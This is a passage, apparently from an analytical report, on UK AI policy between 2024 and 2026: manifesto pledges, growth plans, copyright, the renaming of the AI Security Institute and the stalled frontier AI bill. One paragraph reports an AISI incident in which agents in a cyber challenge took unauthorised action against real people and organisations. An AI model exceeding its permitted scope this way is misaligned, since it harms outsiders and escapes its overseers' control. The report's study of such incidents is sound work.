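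| Green | No specific pledge; precautionary regulation of AI in general | No pledge | Fair access to AI's benefits | Action on bias, discrimination and privacy | Protection of creators' intellectual property |
| Reform UK | No pledge | No pledge | No pledge | No pledge | No pledge |
| SNP | No pledge | No pledge | Investment in research; AI in public services | Open, ethical and transparent public-sector use | No pledge |
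| Plaid Cymru | No pledge | No pledge | No pledge | No pledge | No pledge |

The column on testing bodies has the fewest entries. AISI, then less than eight months old, was the most tangible result of Sunak's summit, but neither he nor Labour made an election promise about its future.

### How far apart the parties were

Commentators disagreed about how much Labour's pledge would change. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) contrasted it with the Conservatives' reliance on voluntary commitments and existing regulators, and expected a different approach if Labour won. *What do the Pope, the Republic of Korea and the Labour manifesto*, from the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the Conservative government had already suggested binding regulation for the same few companies.

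By the summer of 2024 Labour and the Conservatives broadly agreed on who might need regulating, but only Labour made an unconditional promise to regulate them. The difference was real, though smaller than the terms "voluntary" and "binding" suggest.

The gap over how AI should be used was wider. Open Rights Group's *Party Manifestos 2024* (2024) called investment in AI without laws to prevent harm "irresponsible and dangerous". The group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, wanted Parliament to ban the most harmful uses of AI in policing and immigration. Labour's pledge on frontier AI would have done little about these uses, because the danger comes from what a police force or ministry does with a system, and the system need not be powerful.

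The Greens and Liberal Democrats came closer to what the group wanted. In their policing chapter, the Greens promised to end the use of facial recognition software. According to Withers' *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, the Liberal Democrats proposed a legally binding framework for all biometric surveillance, which identifies people by features such as their faces. Labour was therefore not the only party to offer binding rules on AI, but the smaller parties directed theirs at the organisations using the technology rather than the companies building it, as Labour did.

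The parties also disagreed over Europe. CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) noted that the EU's AI Act was due to enter into force that August. The Greens wanted to align with Europe, and the Liberal Democrats wanted to work on standards with both the EU and the United States. The Conservatives and Reform UK promised to remove more EU-derived law from the statute book. Labour took no position on Europe in its AI promises.

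### A minor subject, with no mention of extinction

AI took up very little of any manifesto. Labour's sentence on binding regulation and deepfakes has 35 words. The whole document has almost 24,000, according to *Wmatrix corpus analysis of UK General Election Manifestos* (2024) by UCREL, a language-research centre at Lancaster University. The Greens' main passage on AI has about 150 words out of 19,000.

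The trade press disagreed about how much the Conservative manifesto said about AI. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) said that AI "features heavily" in it, but ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* (2024) reported that the word appeared infrequently. ITPro's account is better supported. Sunak had spent a year presenting himself as a world leader on AI safety, but he did not mention AI in his foreword or in the list of "bold actions" that followed it. Both concentrated on subjects such as tax, immigration, defence and the health service.

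Manifestos are only a rough guide to what politicians talked about during the campaign. The press reported Labour's pledge on the day it appeared, for example in LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). Mishcon de Reya noted that some commentators feared a "deepfake election", in which fabricated material would mislead voters, but this was not an argument between parties over AI policy. Tucker doubted that AI pledges would be a priority for voters, but saw a marked change since the 2019 election, when AI was almost absent from party literature.

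None of the parties' AI pledges mentioned human extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The Greens came nearest, with a broad reference to "future risks of AI". The Liberal Democrats used the phrase "existential threat" to describe climate change. A year earlier, Sunak and the heads of three AI companies had used similar words about AI in a joint statement.

Tucker thought the variety of the pledges showed that the earlier panic about AI was subsiding. That may be right, but parties write manifestos to win votes, and a remote and disputed danger is harder to campaign on than hospital waiting lists. Labour's pledge also makes most sense if its leaders were still worried about what frontier models might do. They could have promised a general AI law, which would have been easier to explain to someone rejected for a job after an automated screening. Instead they promised a law for the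 few companies whose models had prompted the warnings in 2023, and did not tell voters what it was meant to prevent.

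## Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan and the growth agenda

Labour had put its promise to regulate frontier AI developers in the growth chapter of its manifesto, and in office it turned to growth first. However, it began in August 2024 by shelving £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Of this, £800 million was for a University of Edinburgh supercomputer 50 times faster than any then in Britain, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power.

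DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative spokesman, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. Both claims could be true, since one year's surplus does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build. Kyle was still defending the decision in November, when he told MPs that the project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine.

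Within about a year, Labour had again promised Edinburgh a national supercomputer, costing up to £750 million. By then, ministers had a plan that treated computing power as a foundation of economic growth.

### Clifford's 50 recommendations

Shortly before the cuts became public, Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, to write that plan. DSIT published it on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Labour wanted Britain to have the highest sustained growth in the G7, and Clifford found it hard to imagine achieving that without AI. He expected AI to make businesses and public services more productive, and he wanted private investors to pay for much of the construction, which suited a government that had just cancelled projects for lack of money.

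Clifford's first group of recommendations covered computing power, data, skills and regulation. The second covered adopting AI, especially in public services, where officials would pilot tools and expand the ones that worked. He also wanted Britain to have a stake in frontier companies, so that it would be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

Clifford's best-known target was to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. He assumed that a pound spent on AI chips would by then buy eight times as much computing, so twenty times the capacity would need only about two and a half times the spending on chips. But he also assumed that computing requirements would keep growing fourfold every year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years. On those figures, the expansion would help universities and start-ups but would not let them keep up with frontier companies. Clifford accepted this,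 and expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of Britain's supply.

Private data centres would provide most of the remaining computing capacity. To attract them, he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where developers would get quicker planning decisions and help with electricity supply. He suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland as places that already had energy capacity.

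The government replied the same day. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), it agreed outright to 47 of the 50 recommendations, although commentators often say it accepted them all. It partly agreed to two, on visas and on an archive of British media for training AI, and answered one on copyright by pointing to a consultation.

### Safety and the regulators' duty to promote growth

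On frontier safety, Clifford mainly recommended that ministers keep funding AISI. He also thought it essential that they quickly clarify how they would regulate frontier models, and said any regulation should make it a top priority to preserve the capability, trust and collaboration that AISI had built up. Since AISI depended on companies' consent, this was an argument for a law that the companies could accept. DSIT replied that it would consult on legislation and intended to make AISI a statutory body. It said the law would protect the public from critical risks and also provide certainty to "help kickstart growth".

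The law firm BCLP (2025) noted that ministers had not clarified the regulatory regime any further. TechRepublic's *UK's New AI Action Plan* found few references to safety compared with measures to encourage innovation in the first group of recommendations.

On balance, Clifford concluded that underinvesting in AI and underpreparing for it were much more dangerous than the opposite. He called investment an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from existing AI, and if it continued, Britain would have a stake in the technology and some influence over its safety. The bet looks less one-sided to people who fear losing control of AI, because they see rapid progress itself as the danger. Clifford's best reply is that Britain is too small to change the global pace much, so it would lose influence by staying out without making anyone safer.

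Clifford was bolder about existing regulators. Many already have a legal "growth duty" to take economic growth into account. He wanted ministers to tell regulators to support safe innovation, and regulators to publish each year what they had done for AI-driven growth, including how long their licensing decisions took. If that failed, he suggested giving a central body a "higher risk tolerance" and legal powers to license trials of AI products, overriding sector regulators' rules. The body would take on liability for the risks.

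DSIT agreed to the annual reporting but did not commit to the central body. By January 2026 it was gathering evidence on a related idea, the AI Growth Lab, in which officials would supervise trials of products that current rules held back. Labour had not yet introduced its promised rules for frontier developers, and it was asking regulators to make existing rules easier for other businesses.

### Zones, pledges and the wait for electricity

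More than 200 local authorities and investors had expressed interest in hosting a growth zone by April 2025, according to the UK government's *Investors and local authorities gear up*. By January 2026, ministers had designated five: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, two in Wales and one in Lanarkshire. In its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), DSIT said it had met 38 of its 50 commitments and credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs.

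Ministers' figures are hard to reconcile. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), given the same month, the technology secretary said that just four zones would generate £100 billion, more than three times her own department's total. She did not explain how she had reached that figure. Both totals are for investment expected from companies, and neither shows how much they had spent.

Ministers had said the North East AI growth zone could attract up to £20 billion. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption obtained DSIT's explanation of that figure for its report *Zoned Out* (2026). *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a summary by a blogger who advised on the report, says DSIT described the figure as an estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres in the region had planning permission six months before ministers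 announced the zone, and developers planned no others.

The job figures are also weak. The campaign group Foxglove (2026), working with the Financial Times, challenged a claim that one data centre in Northumberland would create 4,000 jobs. EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT later acknowledged that its estimates for the region had come from the developer. A minister put direct jobs in the North East zone at 1,600, including 1,200 in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 for each of the ten data centres.

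American companies made some of the largest pledges. Donald Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, including £22 billion from Microsoft. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the deal because of wider trade disputes.

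The government also signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The agreements mainly covered the use of the companies' models in public services and science. OpenAI's also covered investment in data centres and sharing information with AISI. Ministers were thus seeking services and investment from companies that Labour had promised to regulate and whose models AISI examined.

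Electricity became the main obstacle to building data centres. In a policy paper of November 2025, the UK government admitted that the system for connecting to the grid was "vastly oversubscribed" and said it would reserve capacity for growth zones. According to figures published in July 2026 by the energy regulator, Ofgem, and reported in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026), about 315 data centre projects were waiting for 73 gigawatts, and about 2 gigawatts were connected. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Many of the applications were probably speculative, since ministers had already promised to clear such projects from the queue.

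There were few signs that designation had sped up planning at Culham, the first zone. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported that South Oxfordshire granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five the year before. Nationally, only 13% of planned data centre capacity was under construction in October 2026, and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant, according to research covered in Koopman's *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026). Will Stone, one of the researchers, suggested that demand for computing in Britain might also be low. If so, faster grid connections would solve only part of the problem.

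By then, Microsoft had withdrawn from a large data centre in Essex planned with the British company Nscale, after delays in securing power. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that a shortage of grid power would delay Nscale's supercomputer, billed as the country's largest for AI.

Burnham's government kept the policy and added conditions. In the October 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, offered strategically important data centres priority access to the grid if their developers made commitments on local jobs, investment and the environment. In November the growth minister said that construction would continue because data centres were "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). The Greens accused Labour of being "charmed by corporate lobbyists" (Barber, 2026, *Green Party accuses Labour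 of being 'charmed by corporate lobbyists'*).

### Which risks ministers talked about

In his foreword to the government's January 2025 response to the plan, Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". He mentioned safety once, as something Britain already excelled at. Introducing the plan to Parliament, Kyle said that anything less than fully embracing the opportunity would be a dereliction of duty.

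Kyle was most concerned about the danger of depending on other countries. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, delivered two days before he left the post, he compared the competition over AI to the Cold War race for microchips, which the Soviet Union lost by copying American designs. He warned that a country without its own AI industry would always be "beholden to others". He told regulators to get products to market quickly "without sacrificing safety", and described checking AI systems as a profession that could be worth up to £18.8 billion to the economy. He did not mention AISI or the dangers of frontier models.

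Kendall spoke more about harm. In January 2026 she told a Bloomberg audience that the government would succeed only if people were confident the technology was safe and had support through the changes it brought. Her example of a safety failure was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. She also said that "some jobs will go" and announced a unit to study AI's effects on work. She presented AISI as one of Britain's competitive advantages.

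Narayan, the AI minister, made a more philosophical case two weeks later in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (2026). Drawing on the Victorian designer William Morris, he asked whether people would control technology or serve it. His examples were Grok and the fear of unemployment, though the question could also have led him to discuss loss of control over AI. He answered that Britain needed to own more technology before it could demand more influence over it.

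By June 2026 ministers were presenting their policy as a middle way. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer rejected both ignoring AI and removing its guardrails. He worried about wealth and power gathering in fewer hands, and said AI would "carry consent" only if people saw benefits in their own communities. He also called on technology companies to stop children's devices from sending or receiving sexually explicit images, and said he would change the law if they refused.

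In *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*, Kendall gave the broadest list of risks that week, naming defence and national security, jobs, inequality and democracy, but said that calls to stop AI would betray British talent and would not work. She also praised Ineffable, a British firm she described as an "AI superintelligence company", and said the government's new £500 million investment fund, Sovereign AI, had invested in it. She mentioned superintelligence only as the firm's business, whereas Sunak had raised it as a danger.

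None of these speeches discussed loss of control or human extinction. Ministers were addressing founders, investors and executives, so one would expect them to focus on opportunity, but Starmer and Kendall still mentioned other dangers.

### The copyright fight of 2025

Copyright was the AI issue on which Labour faced the strongest opposition in Parliament, and its manifesto had made no pledge on the subject. Developers train models on large amounts of text, images and music. British law allowed people to copy works without permission for computer analysis in non-commercial research, but it had no equivalent exception for companies.

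In December 2024 ministers consulted on creating a copyright exception for AI training. Their preferred option, which was close to the EU's system, would have let companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the rights. Clifford, whose plan appeared while the consultation was open, urged ministers to make British rules at least as competitive as the EU's, arguing that uncertainty was holding back both AI and the creative industries. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that they would have to opt out of something they had never agreed to, often with no practical way of doing so.

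Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. She wanted the bill to make AI companies respect British copyright law and disclose which works they had used. She argued that copyright owners could not enforce their existing rights without knowing who had copied their work. Ministers replied that they should settle transparency together with the rest of copyright policy, after considering the responses to the consultation.

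Peers backed Kidron repeatedly between January and June 2025. On 12 May they voted for a transparency requirement by 272 to 125. Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and many independents supported it, and most of those opposed were Labour peers. Two days later Labour's majority in the Commons removed it by 297 to 168, against Conservative and Liberal Democrat opposition. The Lords reinstated versions of the requirement several times before giving way, and the bill became law in June without it. She had won a requirement for ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

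The parties' positions depended partly on who was in office. In 2022 Conservative ministers proposed a copyright exception for AI training with no right to opt out, then dropped it after the creative industries protested. Three years later their party joined others in opposing Labour's narrower exception.

Ministers eventually retreated as well, saying when they published the report in March 2026 that they no longer had a preferred option. Clifford had called for an urgent resolution more than a year earlier, but neither the AI companies nor the creative industries had obtained the law they wanted. The progress DSIT could point to was voluntary. Its Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised collections, was being piloted with 12 cultural institutions in January 2026.

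### Whether growth displaced safety

The charge that growth displaced safety fits what happened to the planned legislation. In January 2025 DSIT gave spring 2025 as the timetable for its promised consultation on a frontier AI law. A year later its progress report discussed safety and regulation at some length but did not mention the consultation or the plan to make AISI statutory.

Spending on testing does not support the charge. AISI grew from 23 technical researchers in early 2024 to more than 100 two years later, by which time it had tested 30 frontier models. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. Labour promised much more to other parts of its AI policy, including £2 billion for public computing and £1.1 billion for British AI hardware, but supercomputers are expensive, so the difference is weak evidence of its priorities.

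Ministers answered that growth depended on safety. DSIT called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth", repeating Donelan's argument about public trust. This is a good reason to address harms that people notice, such as fabricated sexual images or a faulty medical tool, because these could put them off using AI. It is a weaker reason to address the risk that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. A patient deciding whether to trust an AI-assisted X-ray is unlikely to be thinking about that risk, and it would probably damage public trust only after the harm had happened.

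Labour followed this pattern. Starmer threatened technology companies with a new law over explicit images on children's phones, a danger parents could easily understand. He did not threaten frontier AI developers with legislation in the same speech, though his party had promised two years earlier to regulate them.

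## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute and what changed

While the promised law was still pending, AISI kept testing frontier models with the companies' consent. In February 2025, a month after the action plan appeared, Kyle renamed the institute and listed subjects it would not study. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI. The timing gave reason to suspect that he was trying to please the Trump administration.

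### The refusal in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul, on 10 and 11 February. The closing declaration had 60 signatories, including China, according to the Law Gazette. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) says they committed to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but a spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", but Downing Street denied following their lead, saying "This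 isn't about the US" in a statement carried by LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*.

The United States gave no reasons, but its vice-president, JD Vance, had argued in his summit speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. Britain's stated complaint, that the declaration was too weak on security, was therefore nearly the opposite of Vance's concern about too much regulation.

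Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Ministers never became more specific, and when a peer asked about the refusal in July, Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated the spokesperson's February answer almost word for word.

The complaint about practical clarity is not very convincing, because Britain had promoted a declaration without firm commitments at Bletchley. The complaint about national security is more convincing, since Kyle was about to make security the focus of AISI's public image. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons noted that Labour was still promising statutory rules for the most powerful systems, and suggested that the refusal might be more about "rhetoric and signals" to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy.

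### What Kyle added, dropped and kept

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out plans for a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses.

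The same announcement ruled out work on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in Munich that AISI's staff were scientists, and that it was not for them to decide what counted as discrimination. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, to explain where the work on bias would go. According to Kyle (2025), his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for biased systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and reliable.

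Loss of control stayed in the institute's remit, but the press release didn't mention it, listing weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse instead. Kyle gave a fuller account in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that AISI's researchers wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. Meyer (2025) published *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* in Fortune before Kyle had spoken, and its headline was wrong about loss of control, the risk that most people in the field mean by "safety".

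Kyle also gave AISI more work on fraud and child abuse images, which were already hurting people, so the change was not simply a shift from present harms to future ones. He removed from its remit the harms people suffer when an organisation uses an AI system as intended and the system treats them unfairly.

### A signal to Washington

Kyle's reference to freedom of speech is the best evidence that he had an American audience in mind. AISI's founding plan of 2023 covered bias but did not list freedom of speech as a subject, so he was ruling out work that the institute had never announced. This makes most sense as reassurance to people who suspected the institute of policing opinion. He also praised American companies for leading on security and promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

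Kyle said the name now matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. That may be true, and he may also have chosen the words with Washington in mind.

If Kyle hoped to secure favourable treatment, the results were poor. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, cutting off foreign users. Starmer's government asked for an exemption, and the answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The refusal is weak evidence about Kyle's motives sixteen months earlier, but it shows that British goodwill counted for little once Washington had decided that a model was a matter of US national security.

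### A clarification of existing work

Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, said in the announcement that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle said its work would not change. Most of what AISI did over the next two years supports both statements.

The institute did not shrink, as its growing staff and its spending-review settlement showed. Bloomberg called it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Ministers often boasted of its funding too. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office, which the institute is now part of, described it as the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

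AISI's best-known evaluation, published on 13 April 2026, tested the hacking ability of a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model had to carry out a simulated attack on a computer network by completing 32 steps in sequence. Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reports that it also succeeded almost three-quarters of the time on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. (AISI is not a regulator, despite the headline.) Two days later, Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026) warned business leaders that new models could do hacking work that had previously needed rare expertise.

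A name that included "security" suited that work well but was a looser fit for AISI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million set up with foreign, corporate and charitable partners. A ministry concerned only with hackers and terrorists would have had little reason to fund this research, which directly addresses loss of control.

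The following summer AISI encountered a small version of the problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that its staff ran 122 times on several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, and the institute published its account a week later. The episode reflects badly on AISI's test design, which exposed outsiders to a risk they had not accepted. It is also some of the clearest evidence that AISI still studies dangers from models themselves as well as from criminals using them.

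Developers' use of the findings is harder to establish. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* credits AISI with "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers helped the company find specific vulnerabilities and improve its wider approach to security, and that deeper access made their work more effective. CAISI is AISI's American counterpart. Both the minister and the company had an interest in the partnership looking useful, but the company's account is at least specific about what it learned.

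### A real narrowing

Critics objected to the new remit for different reasons. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. He thought the government risked neglecting harms it had promised to tackle through the institute, and said someone still needed to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, focused on the defence partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It argued that using frontier models for national security could endanger that security, because the models were vulnerable to cyber-attack.

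The critics were right that Kyle had removed something, because AISI had planned in 2023 to have government scientists examine frontier models for bias before their release. The two programmes he named to Onwurah encourage other people to build fairer systems and check them, and neither, as he described it, would include that testing. The practical loss may have been small if Hogarth was right about the institute's priorities from the start, but the lost work concerned the harms that Sunak's critics had accused him of neglecting.

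The record therefore supports Hogarth on most of AISI's work and the critics on bias. Washington's influence is most visible in Kyle's choice of words. All the testing still depended on companies agreeing to it.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

For three years the companies generally did agree. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then the White House had issued an executive order asking developers for an exclusive first look at certain advanced models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that this preview was nominally voluntary and came before access for any other "trusted partner", and that the threshold for including a model was classified.

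On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a group of approved organisations. The Financial Times reported the following week that the company had not given it to AISI first, though comparable American bodies had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said this was the first time this had happened with a major model. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

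Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out. It came closest to an explanation in its blog post announcing the model, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to extend access in the US and abroad. The statement was about customers rather than testers, but it suggested that Anthropic did not feel free to decide alone who could have the model.

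The Cabinet Office responded for the British government in a statement to ITPro and did not criticise Anthropic. It said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and others, and had just tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. A spokesperson added that no country could tackle the risks alone (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

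AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was answering complaints from Parliament that week on a different subject. Byrne (2026), the Labour chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to him on 7 September that MPs had asked in July to meet the institute, seeking evidence for their inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce, and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI had then offered a date when they would be away. AISI had no legal powers but was still accountable to Parliament, and Byrne told de Zoete that public institutions should not behave this way.

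Anthropic faced no penalty for Mythos 5.1 because it had broken no rule. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said an institute that relied on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about the loss to safety generally because he thought AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, expected the US government to keep treating its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

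Newton-Rex's remedy might not have worked here, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A British law would have applied only once the company wanted British customers, when others would already have been using the model. The EU has an AI Act, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, and still lacked the new version. ENISA does not enforce the Act, however, so its difficulties are weak evidence about what a legal duty can achieve.

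Ten days after releasing the model, Anthropic proposed giving governments the legal power to block the release of models that posed significant catastrophic risks. It also wanted independent assessments and penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Wants Governments to Stop 'Catastrophic' AI Models Before They Are Deployed* (2026).

The Next Web had suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The early signs were bad for AISI. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI's cooperation over Astra, the Cabinet Office's main reassurance, had lasted only a few weeks.

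On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

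Testing had resumed on the old terms by December. In the written answer *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a Foreign Office minister told a Conservative MP on 3 December that AISI continued to test the most capable models before deployment. The next day White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to Byrne that the company greatly valued its work with the institute. Anthropic could still withhold its next model, whether by its own choice or at the White House's request.

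## The frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation, but its first legislative programme did not include a frontier AI bill. In *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), which King Charles read to Parliament on 17 July, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. They did not promise a bill or a draft bill on AI, though they made firmer commitments on other subjects. For example, they promised a bill to create a football regulator and a draft bill to ban conversion practices, which aim to change a person's sexuality or gender identity.

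The official briefing notes did not describe the planned law either, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, Coulter (2024) quoted the investor Nathan Benaich, who said AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief", and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who wanted a bill as soon as possible.

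Ministers later made the speech sound more definite than it was. In a written statement on 3 February 2025, they cited it as the announcement of "highly targeted legislation" that would deliver the manifesto commitment (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### What the bill was expected to do

Kyle described the bill at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, the day after the American presidential election. He said Britain's voluntary agreement on AI testing was working, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would make such agreements with leading developers legally binding. It would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation with some independence from ministers. Computing reported that he assured technology firms the bill would not become a "Christmas tree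 bill", to which everyone adds a favourite proposal.

He explained his reasons to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December. He said he could not imagine anyone going on television to defend leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code among companies (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, transcript, 2024). He also reassured the industry, "which might be listening", that he would not change the code itself and was "merely" giving it a legal basis.

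That would have been harder than Kyle suggested, because governments and companies had not written their commitments as law. At Bletchley they had agreed that working together on testing was important, which is too vague for a court to enforce. At Seoul each company had promised to set its own limits on risk. A law holding companies to those limits would have bound each to a different standard, with the strictest duties falling on the most cautious company. The law would also have achieved little if companies could freely rewrite their limits, so ministers would have needed someone to approve changes. Kyle did not tell the committee who would enforce the code.

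His case for an independent AISI was simpler. He wanted Parliament to set its long-term objectives in law so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it. About ten weeks later he renamed the institute and ruled out work on bias. He might still have been able to do both under a new law, but statutory objectives could have made it harder to narrow the institute's work simply by announcing a change.

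Ministers were less clear about whether companies would have to let AISI test their models. Kyle's conference remarks suggested that they would. In a Lords debate two weeks later, Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former government chief scientific adviser, confirmed both of the bill's main aims. But when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one" because it made big companies want to come to the institute (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

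The government repeated its plans in January 2025, in its reply to an earlier report by the Commons science committee. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, but said putting AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role". The following month, Labour sources told the Guardian that the bill would have required companies to hand over their models for testing.

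These accounts are compatible if ministers meant to make companies test their own models and report the results, while leaving AISI to negotiate access. Kyle had promised something close to this in opposition. But AISI would still have needed companies' consent for access, and Anthropic could lawfully have released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute.

Vallance said the law would apply to systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", as companies moved towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Existing regulators would continue to oversee the use of AI in fields such as medicine and nuclear power. Allison Gardner, a Labour member of the science committee, worried that ministers were paying too little attention to what happened to AI products after their release. Kyle replied that AISI would focus on testing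 before release, and that regulators would be responsible afterwards.

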